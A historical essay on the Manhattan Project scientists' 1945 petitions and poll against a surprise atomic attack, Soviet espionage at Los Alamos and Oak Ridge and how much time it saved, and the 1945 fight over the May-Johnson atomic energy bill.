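Wigner took a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge, where scientists at the Clinton Laboratories were already meeting to discuss the politics of atomic energy. They wrote their own text, and it was this one that asked for a demonstration. The signers wanted the world to see the weapon's power whatever happened in the war with Japan, because they thought world opinion could then keep the peace. They wrote that before using the bomb "without restriction", the United States should describe and demonstrate the weapon's power and give Japan time to consider. They did not say where the demonstration should take place or whether it should have a target.

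The petition spread quickly until the Army stopped it. Officers argued that the petition endangered security by implying that the project had a usable bomb. According to the journalist Peter Wyden, whom Gest quotes, a colonel "bawled out" Wigner. Wyden counted 88 signatures at Oak Ridge, but Gest found 67 in the archive. Wyden wrote that many more people were ready to sign, so 67 may understate the petition's support.

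None of the three petitions Gest counted was in favour of using the bomb, and he describes their message as essentially the same. But Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army's officer in charge at Oak Ridge, wrote that Szilárd's petition had set off "the other petitions" and that the papers, taken together, generally supported the existing plans. His account could suggest that some scientists had petitioned for the bomb's use.

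### Why Los Alamos did not sign

Szilárd asked Edward Teller to collect signatures at Los Alamos. *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945) is dated 4 July, though *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) dates the letter to 2 July. Teller wrote that he had decided to do nothing. He had no hope of clearing his conscience, and he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He would quit if Szilárd convinced him that the moral objections were valid, but he did not think he should start protesting.

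His main argument was that the scientists had no right to a voice in the bomb's use just because they happened to have built it. He thought that right belonged to the people as a whole, so scientists should press for an end to secrecy and make the facts known. He saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon and thought the only hope was to end war itself. Showing people how terrible the next war would be might help, and for that purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing".

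Szilárd and Teller both started from the fact that the public did not know about the bomb. Szilárd concluded that the scientists had to speak because nobody else could, while Teller wanted to inform the public first and let it decide. But Teller expected the secrecy to end only when the military situation allowed, which in practice meant after the bombing. His principle could give the public a say over later weapons, but it left the decision on first use to a few officials. His argument that using the bomb in combat would educate the public closely resembled what Szilárd had told Bush eighteen months earlier.

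Teller later blamed Oppenheimer for talking him out of circulating the petition. In an interview that the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes, Teller said he was ashamed of having given in to Oppenheimer's argument that scientists knew too little to meddle in politics. But the letter doesn't read as if he had given in. Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy with a note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views, "at least in the main points". The historian Martin Sherwin also sees evidence that the two never disagreed on the matter. Oppenheimer may well have advised Teller against the petition, but Teller seems to have needed little persuading.

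In his memoirs, Teller regretted that the scientists had not worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo or sent Truman a plan. Wellerstein considers this a fair criticism. He writes that the project put enormous effort into making the bomb deadlier and none into the technical problems of a demonstration. The Scientific Panel's remark in June that it could propose no suitable demonstration looks weaker because nobody had been assigned to design one.

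Gest found evidence that Oppenheimer dissuaded Teller, but not that he banned the petition, as some accounts say. Either way, few people at Los Alamos had a chance to sign. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, but she believed the military had made its decision long before.

The Met Lab's scientists had more time to reflect than those at Los Alamos, which adequately explains why the petition and the Franck Report came from Chicago but explains less about who was willing to sign. Robert Wilson's meeting had shown that people at Los Alamos could make time to discuss the bomb. At Oak Ridge, where Wigner circulated the petition, scientists signed readily until the Army intervened. No one at Los Alamos was willing to circulate it, and the laboratory's director opposed it. The number of scientists who would have signed there is unknown, though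 the closeness of the test would probably have kept it down.

### The poll

While the petition was going round, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Met Lab, to find out what its scientists thought. According to *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), eight section chiefs showed the questions to members of their groups one at a time, and each voter put the number of the option closest to their view in an envelope. Daniels dated the vote to Thursday, 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday, so either the day or the date is wrong.

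| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender", from the military point of view, "at minimum human cost to our armed forces" | 23 | 15% |
| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan", followed by "renewed opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapon is employed" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give "an experimental demonstration in this country, with representatives of Japan present", then "a new opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapons" | 39 | 26% |
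| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons, but make public experimental demonstration of their effectiveness" | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep all work on the new weapons "as secret as possible" and "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

Mitchell says in *On July 4, 1945* that over 80 percent of the scientists wanted only a demonstration. That figure combines options 2, 3 and 4, which total 83 percent. But people who chose 2 or 3 accepted full use of the bomb if Japan still refused to surrender, so only the 11 percent who chose option 4 wanted just a demonstration. Mitchell's other article is closer to the ballot, since it says that over 80 percent favoured a demonstration that might bring about a quick surrender.

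Nichols instead combined options 1 and 2, and later wrote that 61 percent had favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In his letter to Groves, he reported only those two options and offered them as evidence that the better-informed scientists supported the plans.

Both totals depend on the 69 people who chose option 2, and Daniels did not define a "military demonstration". It could have meant an explosion over Japan that killed few people, or an attack on a military target. Compton told Nichols that this option matched his own preference, and a month earlier he had agreed with the Scientific Panel that there was no acceptable alternative to direct military use. He therefore probably had an attack in mind, but some of the voters may have pictured something much less destructive.

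Only 13 percent of those polled wanted to rule out military use in the war, and only 15 percent would leave the method to the military. Most wanted Japan to see some display of the bomb and get another chance to surrender before the United States used it fully. These results don't fit well with the Interim Committee's plan for a surprise attack on a war plant surrounded by houses, and Nichols overstated them when he said they supported it. The poll also left out the petition's central question, whether to publish surrender terms first, so a scientist could sign the petition and vote for option 2 without contradiction.

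### From Chicago to Stimson's office

Szilárd wanted to send the petition straight to the White House. Franck and others insisted on official channels, and he gave in but later regretted it. He handed the petition to Compton on 19 July and asked him to forward it through the War Department. He also asked that only someone authorized to open the President's mail should open the envelope.

Compton passed the papers to Nichols on 24 July with the poll results and urged him to hurry. Nichols sent them to Groves the next day and recommended forwarding them to the President "with the proper comments". He thought this would encourage scientists with political ideas to keep to proper channels, where the Army could control them. Groves kept the papers until 1 August, when a messenger took them to Stimson's office. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put them in the secret file.

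In May 1946 Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, wrote a memorandum explaining why the papers had gone no further. He said that the proper authorities had already settled the question of use, and that scientists had had an adequate chance to express their views through the Scientific Panel. He added that sending the petition on would have served no useful purpose, particularly since Truman was out of the country. Truman's absence is a weak reason, because Stimson's office had been sending messages about the bomb to Potsdam throughout the conference. Arneson also described the petition as urging that the bomb not be used in the present war, which leaves out the condition central to the final text. The Scientific Panel had reported in June, a month before the petition, and had taken the opposite position.

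Some published accounts get this route wrong. A Nuclear Museum profile confuses the petition with the March memorandum when it says that Szilárd circulated a letter to President Roosevelt and then tried to send it through Eleanor Roosevelt. Other writers, including Gest, say that Stimson was still in Europe when the papers arrived, but elsewhere in his memoir Gest notes that Stimson had returned on 30 July. If that date is right, Stimson could have read the petition five days before Hiroshima.

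Gest found the envelope in the archive, torn open roughly and without a receipt mark. It held a single copy of the petition with twelve signatures, including Szilárd's and Wigner's. Gest regretted that Truman never saw the petition but doubted that it could have stopped the bombing so late. Szilárd said in 1960 that he had not thought it likely to change events.

### Reprisals

After Hiroshima, Szilárd told the Army's representative in Chicago that he was declassifying the petition, and the representative did not object. In August he informed the White House that he planned to publish it. Groves then had it classified as secret again. When Szilárd demanded a reason in writing, an intelligence officer answered, in a letter stamped "Secret", that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. Szilárd complained to the president of the University of Chicago that the Army was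 treating anything that might hurt the government's prestige as secret, well beyond what Congress had intended in the Espionage Act. Nichols also warned him that "loose talk and speculation" by people connected with the project endangered the nation. The petition stayed classified until the late 1950s.

Groves had been looking for evidence against Szilárd before the bombing. On 4 July he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Lord Cherwell, who was Churchill's scientific adviser and had once employed Szilárd at Oxford. In their exchange, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945), Groves asked Cherwell what he and Szilárd had discussed in Washington in May 1943. If Szilárd had revealed secrets, the Army could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilárd's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness" and that Szilárd had refused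 to discuss a technical point because he now worked for the American government.

The Nuclear Museum places this inquiry after the petition had failed, but Groves wrote his letter one day after the date on the first draft and may not yet have known about the petition. He had disliked Szilárd for years, and Szilárd's visit to Byrnes had angered him only weeks earlier. The letter is good evidence that Groves wanted a case against Szilárd, but much weaker evidence that the petition was the reason.

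The main evidence about the other signers is a pair of undated lists kept in the same archive file as the petition. Gene Dannen, who published the names, thinks that officials drew up one in late 1945 and the other in late 1946. They marked each signer "Important" or "Not Important" and in many cases noted when the person had left the project. Dannen concludes that they used the lists for administrative retaliation. That is possible, but an officer could also have used them to show that the petition had little significant support, much as Nichols had tried to do in July. The departure dates are weak evidence of retaliation, since wartime staff were leaving anyway as the project wound down.

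The Nuclear Museum says that few signers could keep working on weapons, because many could not get security clearances and others objected on moral grounds. It gives no names or numbers, and Dannen does not identify anyone who lost a job or a clearance for signing. Szilárd was not criminally charged, and he left physics for biology in 1946.

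## Soviet espionage and the length of the American monopoly

In July 1945, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell looking for evidence against Szilárd. Four people at Los Alamos were spying for the Soviet Union at the time, and the Army had caught none of them. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist. Bohr had asked Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, and they had refused. Fuchs believed the Soviet Union had a right to know, so he gave it the details himself. On 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the test in New Mexico, the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb that was in effect a copy of the American one. The spies had saved it time, but probably less than the similarity between the bombs suggests.

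### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in the early 1930s and fled to Britain when the Nazis took power. At the start of the war the British interned him as an enemy national, on the Isle of Man and then in Canada. According to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by the British security service MI5, he was back in Edinburgh in 1941 when the British bomb programme recruited him. Late that year, after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, he went to an exiled German Communist and offered to pass on what he was learning. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, gave him a contact. From 1942 he handed secret documents to another agent, Ursula Beurton, at regular meetings in Banbury.

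German police had reported that Fuchs was a Communist, but British officials gave the report little weight because it came from the Gestapo. The blog Coldspur reports that his clearance dragged on for months while his work went ahead. His mentor, Rudolf Peierls, took him to meet Hans Halban, who sat on the programme's five-man technical committee. Some MI5 staff were later horrified that ministries had advanced his career before finishing the checks. When Fuchs went to the United States with a British mission, the British certified him as trustworthy. The Manhattan Project accepted this without further inquiry, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

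During 1944 Fuchs worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, the method of separating uranium-235 with porous barriers. He was one of three British scientists with access to every part of that research at Columbia University. In New York he began to meet Harry Gold, an American who had worked for Soviet intelligence since 1934. *Crime of the Century* (2022) describes their first conversation, over lunch on lower Third Avenue. Fuchs introduced himself as Dr. Klaus Fuchs, but Gold called himself "Raymond" and never gave his real name. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes a GRU report from January 1944 that calls Fuchs a "devout Communist" whose only payment was an occasional gift.

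In August 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos and joined the work on implosion. To squeeze a plutonium core evenly, the designers had to shape explosive charges to focus the blast inward, as a lens focuses light. Theorists had to calculate how the metal would flow under the pressure. In *Oscar Seborer*, an article from the Los Alamos laboratory, Carr (2020) counts Fuchs among the very few people who thoroughly understood that flow. Fuchs wrote reports on his own and with Hans Bethe, and he attended technical meetings that brought the laboratory's divisions together. Gold came to Santa Fe to collect his material. According to Ord, Fuchs had given Moscow a very detailed account of the implosion bomb by October 1945.

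Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the country's main atomic laboratory. MI5 reviewed his record, including the old reports of communist activity, and found nothing incriminating. In November 1947 American officials cleared him again, and the FBI later found no record that the Atomic Energy Commission, the project's civilian successor, had asked it for a check. His name had also appeared in a notebook among the papers from a 1945 spy case in Canada, but according to Time's *SPIES*, nobody thought it significant for a long time.

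American codebreakers finally exposed Fuchs through the Venona project, which deciphered wartime Soviet cables. Some of the cables reported Gold's meetings with an agent called "Rest". Investigators narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls, and in the summer of 1949 they settled on Fuchs. They could not use the cables in court without revealing that the code had been broken, and MI5 found nothing in his letters or telephone calls. So William Skardon, a former policeman, arranged a series of talks with Fuchs, using as a pretext his father's new university post in communist East Germany. In December Skardon told Fuchs that MI5 knew about his spying. Fuchs denied it, but he confessed a month later.

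The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* prints part of the statement Fuchs signed on 27 January 1950. He said he had at first meant to tell the Russians only that work on a bomb was under way, but had agreed to provide more when they asked for details. He thought the worst thing he had done was giving them the principle of the plutonium bomb's design. At Harwell he had begun withholding some information, and he had last handed anything over in February or March 1949. He refused to discuss other aspects of his spying. MI5 would have had little evidence it could use in court if he had kept denying that he was a spy. He received the maximum sentence of fourteen years.

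### The other five

Fuchs's description of Gold led the FBI to arrest Gold in May 1950, and Gold's information led it to David Greenglass in June. Besides Fuchs, at least five people with access to the project's secrets, including Greenglass, spied for the Soviet Union.

| Spy | Access | What he passed, and when | What exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos, working on the plutonium bomb | A description of the implosion bomb and of how to purify plutonium, October 1944 | Decrypted Soviet cables, which the US government released in 1995 |
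| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos, making moulds for the explosive lenses | Sketches and descriptions of the lenses and a diagram of the bomb, 1945 | Gold's information, 1950 |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety officer at Oak Ridge from August 1944 and at Dayton, Ohio, from June 1945 | Plant layouts and details of polonium production, 1944 to early 1946 | An FBI investigation of someone else, 1954 |
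| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge and, from December 1944, at Los Alamos, working on firing circuits | Unknown | A remark to an FBI informant, 1955 |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada, who visited the Met Lab three times | Samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233 and a general report, 1945 | The defection of a Soviet embassy clerk, 1945 |

All five had communist sympathies or connections, but their motives differed. Nunn May had become a Communist before the war. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League at sixteen, and he testified that his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and her husband, Julius, had helped persuade him to spy. Hall said decades later that he had feared what might happen if only the United States had the bomb, a worry that many of the Chicago scientists would have understood.

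Koval was a trained GRU officer. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932 and became a Soviet citizen. In 1940 he arrived in San Francisco on a small tanker. He later wrote to a friend that he had walked through the control point with the captain's family. His biographer, Ann Hagedorn, thinks he acted partly from communist idealism and partly to protect his relatives, according to The Times of Israel's *He was Red Army-trained and had full US security clearance*.

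Nobody outside the intelligence services knew about Seborer until Klehr and Haynes (2019) found his case in FBI files and described it in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. In 1955 Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had been the family's link to Soviet intelligence, wrote down for a Communist friend that Seborer "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", and then burned the paper. Seborer and his brother had left the country in 1951 and were beyond reach. The friend was an FBI informant, and the FBI could not investigate openly without endangering the informant.

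Seborer's importance is uncertain. *The New York Times* claimed in 2020 that he probably knew more than the other Los Alamos spies, but Carr answers that Seborer knew the firing circuit and very little about uranium, plutonium or the physics of the weapon. A Soviet intelligence message from 1947 says his family's group "had hardly been used". But Klehr and Haynes think the group may have worked earlier for the GRU, and the Soviet government gave Seborer a medal in 1964.

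Another supposed spy, "Perseus", probably never existed. KGB officers described him in memoirs in the early 1990s as an unidentified source at Los Alamos. Klehr and Haynes argue that Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and unknown to the public, and note that the officers gave Perseus traits that did not fit Hall. Carr reports a growing consensus that there was no such person. Ord, however, treats him as real and says he passed on summaries of 237 secret research papers in spring 1943. If Perseus is a fiction, the summaries must have come from one or more other people.

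### Why the Army missed them

Compartmentalization limits what disloyal workers can learn, but it doesn't identify them. The Army relied on background checks for that, and the checks were poor. Koval used his real name, but in his Army paperwork he said his parents were dead and invented jobs to cover his years in the Soviet Union. According to a CIA review (2021) of Hagedorn's biography, nobody made more than the most cursory check before Koval received a top-secret clearance. A visit to his home town would probably have exposed him, since neighbours told the FBI in the 1950s that he had talked openly about communism as a boy.

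The scientists were also investigated by the wrong people, or at least by too few. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* reports that Groves distrusted the FBI and preferred to have Army counterintelligence officers investigate his scientists. The FBI did not gain authority to investigate people with access to atomic secrets until three years after Gold first met Fuchs. Counterintelligence concentrated on German agents because the Soviet Union was an ally. Yet there were warnings of Soviet espionage. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Adams later slipped out of the country.

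Army officers watched the scientists, but they paid attention to people who argued or broke minor rules. They compiled a thick and worthless file on Rotblat in late 1944. By then Fuchs had been at Los Alamos for months, and Hall had already described the implosion bomb to the Soviets. The spies gave their superiors little to complain about. Seborer was promoted twice in under six months, and two groups at Los Alamos competed for his time. A friend of Koval's said he knew nobody who hated him. Officers who took dissent as a sign of disloyalty would have had little reason to suspect either man.

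The Army could have sent Koval, Seborer and Greenglass elsewhere with almost no harm to the project, so it can't be defended in their cases by saying it had to choose between talent and clean records. That defence is partly reasonable for Fuchs, who was hard to replace.

### How much one insider could learn

According to Carr, only the scientific staff at Los Alamos were exempt from the need-to-know rule. The four spies there included two scientists, Fuchs and Hall, and two men bound by the rule, Greenglass and Seborer, so their cases give a rough idea of how much difference the rule made. Fuchs could explain how the whole implosion bomb worked, and Hall, though much more junior, could also describe it. Greenglass knew the shapes of the explosive charges, and Seborer knew a circuit.

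Greenglass's testimony indicates that he learned much more than his job required. In 1956, a Los Alamos security official judged that even Seborer could have worked out the basic idea of implosion from what he saw. But a basic idea is far less useful to a weapon designer than Fuchs's calculations, so restricting technicians' access to information did limit the damage the two men could do.

The free discussion at Los Alamos was only one source of what Fuchs knew. He had already learned about gaseous diffusion in New York, because a theorist working on the plant needed to understand all of it. Koval spied at Oak Ridge and Dayton, where the rules were stricter. His job was to measure radiation, which was not confined by the project's internal boundaries, so he had to cross them and could drive a jeep all over Oak Ridge. Feynman had shown that the plant was dangerous when nobody could see the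 whole of it, and the same need for someone with a wide view gave Koval his access.

Gathering the experts therefore made it more likely that the bomb's design would leak, but they had to work together to produce it. Fuchs would have been much less useful to a laboratory that kept him ignorant of his colleagues' work.

The concentration of work at Los Alamos also helped Moscow check what its spies reported. A secret design passed to an intelligence service may contain mistakes or may have been planted by the other side. Hall and Fuchs described the same bomb independently, so the same error or planted detail was unlikely to appear in both accounts. Greenglass's sketches from the machine shop gave Soviet scientists a third source to compare. If the three men had worked on separate parts of the weapon at separate sites, their reports would have overlapped less.

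Koval told Moscow that polonium, a rare radioactive element, was going from Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. The Americans used it to make the implosion bomb's initiator, a small device at the centre that releases neutrons at the right moment to start the chain reaction. The historian David Holloway told Smithsonian Magazine that Koval's report helped the Soviets connect the work at the two places. Even modest information from one spy could therefore make another's more valuable.

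Independent sources were also safer for the Soviets. Gold carried material for both Fuchs and Greenglass, and soon after Fuchs was caught, Greenglass was too. Gold did not carry atomic secrets for Hall, Koval or Seborer, and none of those three went to prison for spying. In August 1950, codebreakers at the US Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA, 1950) reported that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the atomic ring they had been tracking, but Hall was still free.

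### What the material was worth

Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. In its 1951 study, the Joint Committee put the figure at 18 months or more, but it attributed the saving to Fuchs, Greenglass, Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked in Canada and disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950. The committee admitted it had no proof that Pontecorvo had spied, and it did not know about Hall, Koval or Seborer, so its agreement with later estimates is partly luck.

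In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, noted that the latest batch of espionage documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. After the Cold War Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior Soviet weapon scientists, wrote that the whole Soviet people should be "deeply grateful" to Fuchs. Both men were well placed to judge whether the material was useful, but neither estimated in these remarks how many months it saved.

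Some of the most valuable secrets were very short. In March 1943 the Soviets learned, possibly from Fuchs, that a reactor could run on natural uranium, and they almost immediately found the right arrangement themselves. They learned about plutonium the same month. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, estimates that the Soviets saved two years, mainly because they would otherwise have had to wait for the Smyth Report to learn about plutonium. But their programme had only about twenty scientists in 1943, so it could not make full use of the head start.

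The Joint Committee's study stressed a different saving, which was that a country with Fuchs's information could avoid paying for two of the three separation methods used at Oak Ridge. Fuchs knew the third, gaseous diffusion, which turned out to be far superior.

Espionage did not supply uranium. In 1943 the Soviet Union had a couple of tonnes on hand, while a graphite reactor needed about fifty. By the end of the war the Americans and British controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. Kurchatov said that uranium taken from defeated Germany let the Soviets start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier. On these figures, the captured uranium saved about as much time as the lower estimate for all the espionage.

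The dates support the view that materials and industry determined how fast the Soviet project moved. Moscow had a detailed design for the implosion bomb by October 1945 but did not test one until almost four years later. The Americans took a little over two years from opening Los Alamos to testing a bomb. Without the stolen design, Soviet designers might have taken longer than that, since implosion was the hardest scientific problem in the project, but they could have worked on it while others found ore and built reactors. The design probably spared them many mistakes and freed scarce scientists for other tasks. It saved less time than the early news about reactors and plutonium, which affected when the slowest part of the work could begin.

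Britain's case shows that a country could have people who knew how to design a bomb and still be years from building one. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos with official permission, and Fuchs himself worked at Harwell after the war, yet Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was short of money and the Soviet Union gave its bomb a higher priority.

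Stolen information could still matter late in the process. In 2007 the Russian Defence Ministry's newspaper said that the initiator in the 1949 bomb followed the "recipe" Koval had provided. The ministry had every reason to praise Koval, who was being given a posthumous award. Ord traces only some unspecified details of the initiator to Koval's reports, and Greenglass had also passed information about the device.

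### The forecasts and the test of 1949

Americans had disagreed widely about how long their monopoly would last. In September 1944 Bush and Conant told Stimson that any country with good scientific resources could reach the American position of that date in three or four years. The Americans needed another ten months to test a weapon, so the forecast implied a foreign bomb between mid-1948 and mid-1949. The Franck Report estimated three or four years from June 1945, which gave almost the same period. Groves thought it might take as long as twenty years. In October 1946 American intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and over time they leaned towards 1953.

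The Soviet test of August 1949 came weeks after the end of the period the scientists had predicted. They deserve credit for this, but they had not allowed for a large supply of stolen documents. If espionage saved one to two years, a Soviet Union without spies would have tested its bomb between the summer of 1950 and the summer of 1951. The scientists' prediction would then have been a year or two too early, and the intelligence analysts' original range would have been right. The analysts did not know about the spies, and Fuchs did not confess to the British until five months after the test.

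Groves was wrong on either assumption. He relied too heavily on the Soviet uranium shortage, which was real but temporary, as Szilárd and the Franck Report had both expected. The Chicago scientists gave better advice than Groves on the question that mattered most for policy, whether the monopoly would last long enough to rely on, even though he had access to far more information.

### How fast secrets leak

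Ord argues from the example of the spies that even a group with security as good as that of Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough. He thinks AI developers therefore cannot leave work on safety until just before they build the most powerful systems, because they would have almost no lead in which to do it.

His own chronology fits the lower figure well. The British finished the MAUD report in July 1941, and John Cairncross, a private secretary to a minister, sent Moscow a summary that September. The upper figure is less secure because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943, about two years after the Americans isolated it but nearly three years after Turner realized that a reactor would produce it. The estimate also concerns ideas, not finished weapons. Knowing how the implosion bomb worked put the Soviet Union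 months behind the United States in design, but it did not have a bomb until four years after the United States did.

Ord himself raises the main objection, which is that only the Soviet Union had such success, and it had unusual advantages. It had built spy networks before the war, and many educated people in the West sympathized with communism. One American who studied at Cambridge in the 1930s estimated that about 150 people there belonged to communist cells. Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better, and attempts to pay disgusted some of their sources. The wartime alliance also made spying easier to justify. The United States was openly sending the Soviets industrial information and even a kilogram of uranium, though it made sure the uranium was impure.

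The six cases support this, since all of them involved communist sympathies or ties. Dick White, who later ran MI5, thought Fuchs's motives "relatively speaking pure" and described him as a scientist angry that two allies were keeping vital information from a third. A government that inspired no such loyalty would have found it harder to recruit people like Fuchs or Hall. Ord accepts part of the objection but still expects spying to work well, and he suggests a belief in open technology could lead people to leak secrets as communism once did.

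One weakness of the objection is that only the Soviet Union is known to have made a sustained attempt at spying, and it succeeded at Los Alamos, at Oak Ridge and in Canada. Germany and Japan seem to have achieved little by spying on the American project, but there is not much evidence of how hard they tried. Britain and the United States had little need to spy on each other.

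## The scientists' campaign over atomic law and international control, 1945–1946

The scientists who argued against a surprise attack on Japan had sent their views up through the Army and got no answer. After Hiroshima the public knew about the bomb, and Congress had to decide who would run atomic energy in peacetime. Within two months of seeing the government's bill, scientists from the wartime laboratories had helped stop it. In August 1946 Truman signed a different law, which put civilians in charge. But its secrecy rules were in some ways harsher than those the scientists had fought, and the international agreement they wanted even more was never reached.

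### The associations

According to Byers, some of the younger physicists were already holding seminars at the Met Lab on the future of atomic energy during the war, although the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. One of them, John Simpson, recalled that he hadn't known Franck and Szilárd were working on the same questions, because security rules kept junior staff out of their seniors' discussions. After the bombing of Japan, scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed open associations.

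*The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes a movement of young, working scientists. It had a few prominent members, such as Harold Urey, who had gone with Szilárd to see Byrnes, and Edward Condon, briefly the assistant director of Los Alamos. But only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Conant already advised the government and stayed out of the movement.

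The members shared the Franck Report's view that the United States had no lasting secret to protect and needed international control, and some also wanted a world government. Unlike Franck's committee, they were free to say so publicly, but they said little in public for the first two months. Szilárd wrote that the War Department had asked them for "the greatest possible reserve". They also had nothing definite to oppose until the government published its bill.

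### The May–Johnson bill

The Interim Committee, which had advised bombing Japan without warning, prepared the first draft of the peacetime law. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the committee worked with Kenneth Royall of the War Department and William Marbury, a private attorney. EBSCO traces the underlying ideas to Bush's wartime research office and says the two lawyers changed them in important ways. On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress to act. The bill went to the military affairs committees of the House and Senate and became known as the May-Johnson bill, after their chairmen, Andrew May and Edwin Johnson.

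Under the bill, a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy would control atomic energy. It would have custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information, and authority over any research, however small, that involved splitting atoms or turning one element into another, though it would also have to encourage research in universities and hospitals. The commission could make any information secret at its source. Breaking a security rule could bring ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and passing on information with intent to endanger the United States could bring thirty years and $300,000.

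Many scientists called this military control. Drueding thinks that overstates it, since the bill neither required nor barred officers in the top posts. But the scientists had some reason to worry. The War Department had helped write the bill, and they had just spent three years under Groves. Herbert Anderson, who had worked with Fermi on graphite and was now at Los Alamos, reported that people in Chicago expected the bill to lead to an Army man as administrator and a Navy man as deputy, with part-time commissioners too busy elsewhere to restrain them.

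They were also alarmed that the bill made no allowance for an international agreement and contained little about peaceful uses. Howard Curtis of the Oak Ridge association said a foreign scientist who read it would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way". His objection applied the Franck Report's argument about trust to a law.

### Why three of the four panel members supported it

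The House committee heard Groves, Bush, Conant and the Secretary of War on 9 October and then closed its hearings. At about the same time Szilárd brought copies of the bill to Chicago, and the association there met that evening. Anderson, who was visiting, wrote to Willy Higinbotham, chairman of the Los Alamos association, that his confidence in the Scientific Panel was shaken. He suspected its members "were duped" and had never seen the bill.

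Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence sent a telegram for publication that called the bill the product of "well-informed and experienced consideration". They argued that the country needed some form of control at once, because work in the field would stall without it. Oppenheimer later added that a domestic law would give international negotiations something to build on. These were reasonable grounds for wanting a law soon, but they don't explain why Congress had to pass this particular bill.

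Drueding attributes much of the difference to trust. The panel members had worked with senior officials throughout the war and expected them to use broad powers sensibly, while the younger scientists knew the Army mainly through its rules. According to a rumour at the time, Groves had described the bill to the panel aloud and left out the possibility of military control. Nobody has confirmed this, but Oppenheimer's testimony to a congressional committee the following week suggests that he had not studied the bill closely. He said he knew little about it except that "you could do almost anything under that bill", and that a wise commission could operate with almost complete freedom. He was right that the powers were broad, but his colleagues objected that nothing in the bill guaranteed a wise commission.

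Arthur Compton had not signed the telegram. In his testimony he criticized the security rules and complained that the bill had so little about the benefits of atomic energy. Like Oppenheimer, he disliked the younger men's methods. He wrote to his brother that "some of our scientific boys" had confused matters by airing their views with congressmen, and he wanted the associations to make clear that on political matters they spoke as citizens. Drueding points out that neither he nor Oppenheimer seems to have applied this standard to his own advice.

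The argument was fiercest at Los Alamos. According to the American Physical Society, Higinbotham told Chicago on 16 October that "there is no unanimity of opinion here yet". Oppenheimer had telephoned and telegraphed to calm the staff, assuring them that he was improving the bill from within. Drueding suggests that Los Alamos was slower to object because its scientists had been free to talk to one another, while those at Chicago and Oak Ridge had lived under compartmentalization and dreaded more of it. That explanation is plausible, but the Los Alamos scientists were also loyal to Oppenheimer, who had won them their freedom to talk, so the two influences are hard to separate.

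### Lobbying Congress

By 15 October several scientists were working out of the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington. Their protests led the House Military Affairs Committee to reopen its hearings for a day, which its published record, *Atomic power. Atomic energy* (1945), dates to 18 October. Szilárd, Anderson, Compton and Oppenheimer testified. Time's *Terribly More Terrible* described Oppenheimer's support for the bill as halfhearted. He accepted that some secrecy was necessary but told Congress that the gossip of scientists "is the lifeblood of physics".

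At the end of the month, scientists at the four main project sites agreed to send representatives who would meet senators three times a week and explain "just what is at stake". They entertained politicians, wrote to Congress and gave statements to the press, which found them newsworthy. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that some were talking of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, and that the House committee, flooded with protests, had begun to overhaul the bill. Nobody seems to have carried out the threat, and there was little need to, because since August the scientists had been able to discuss openly whatever was in the Smyth Report, the government's account of the project.

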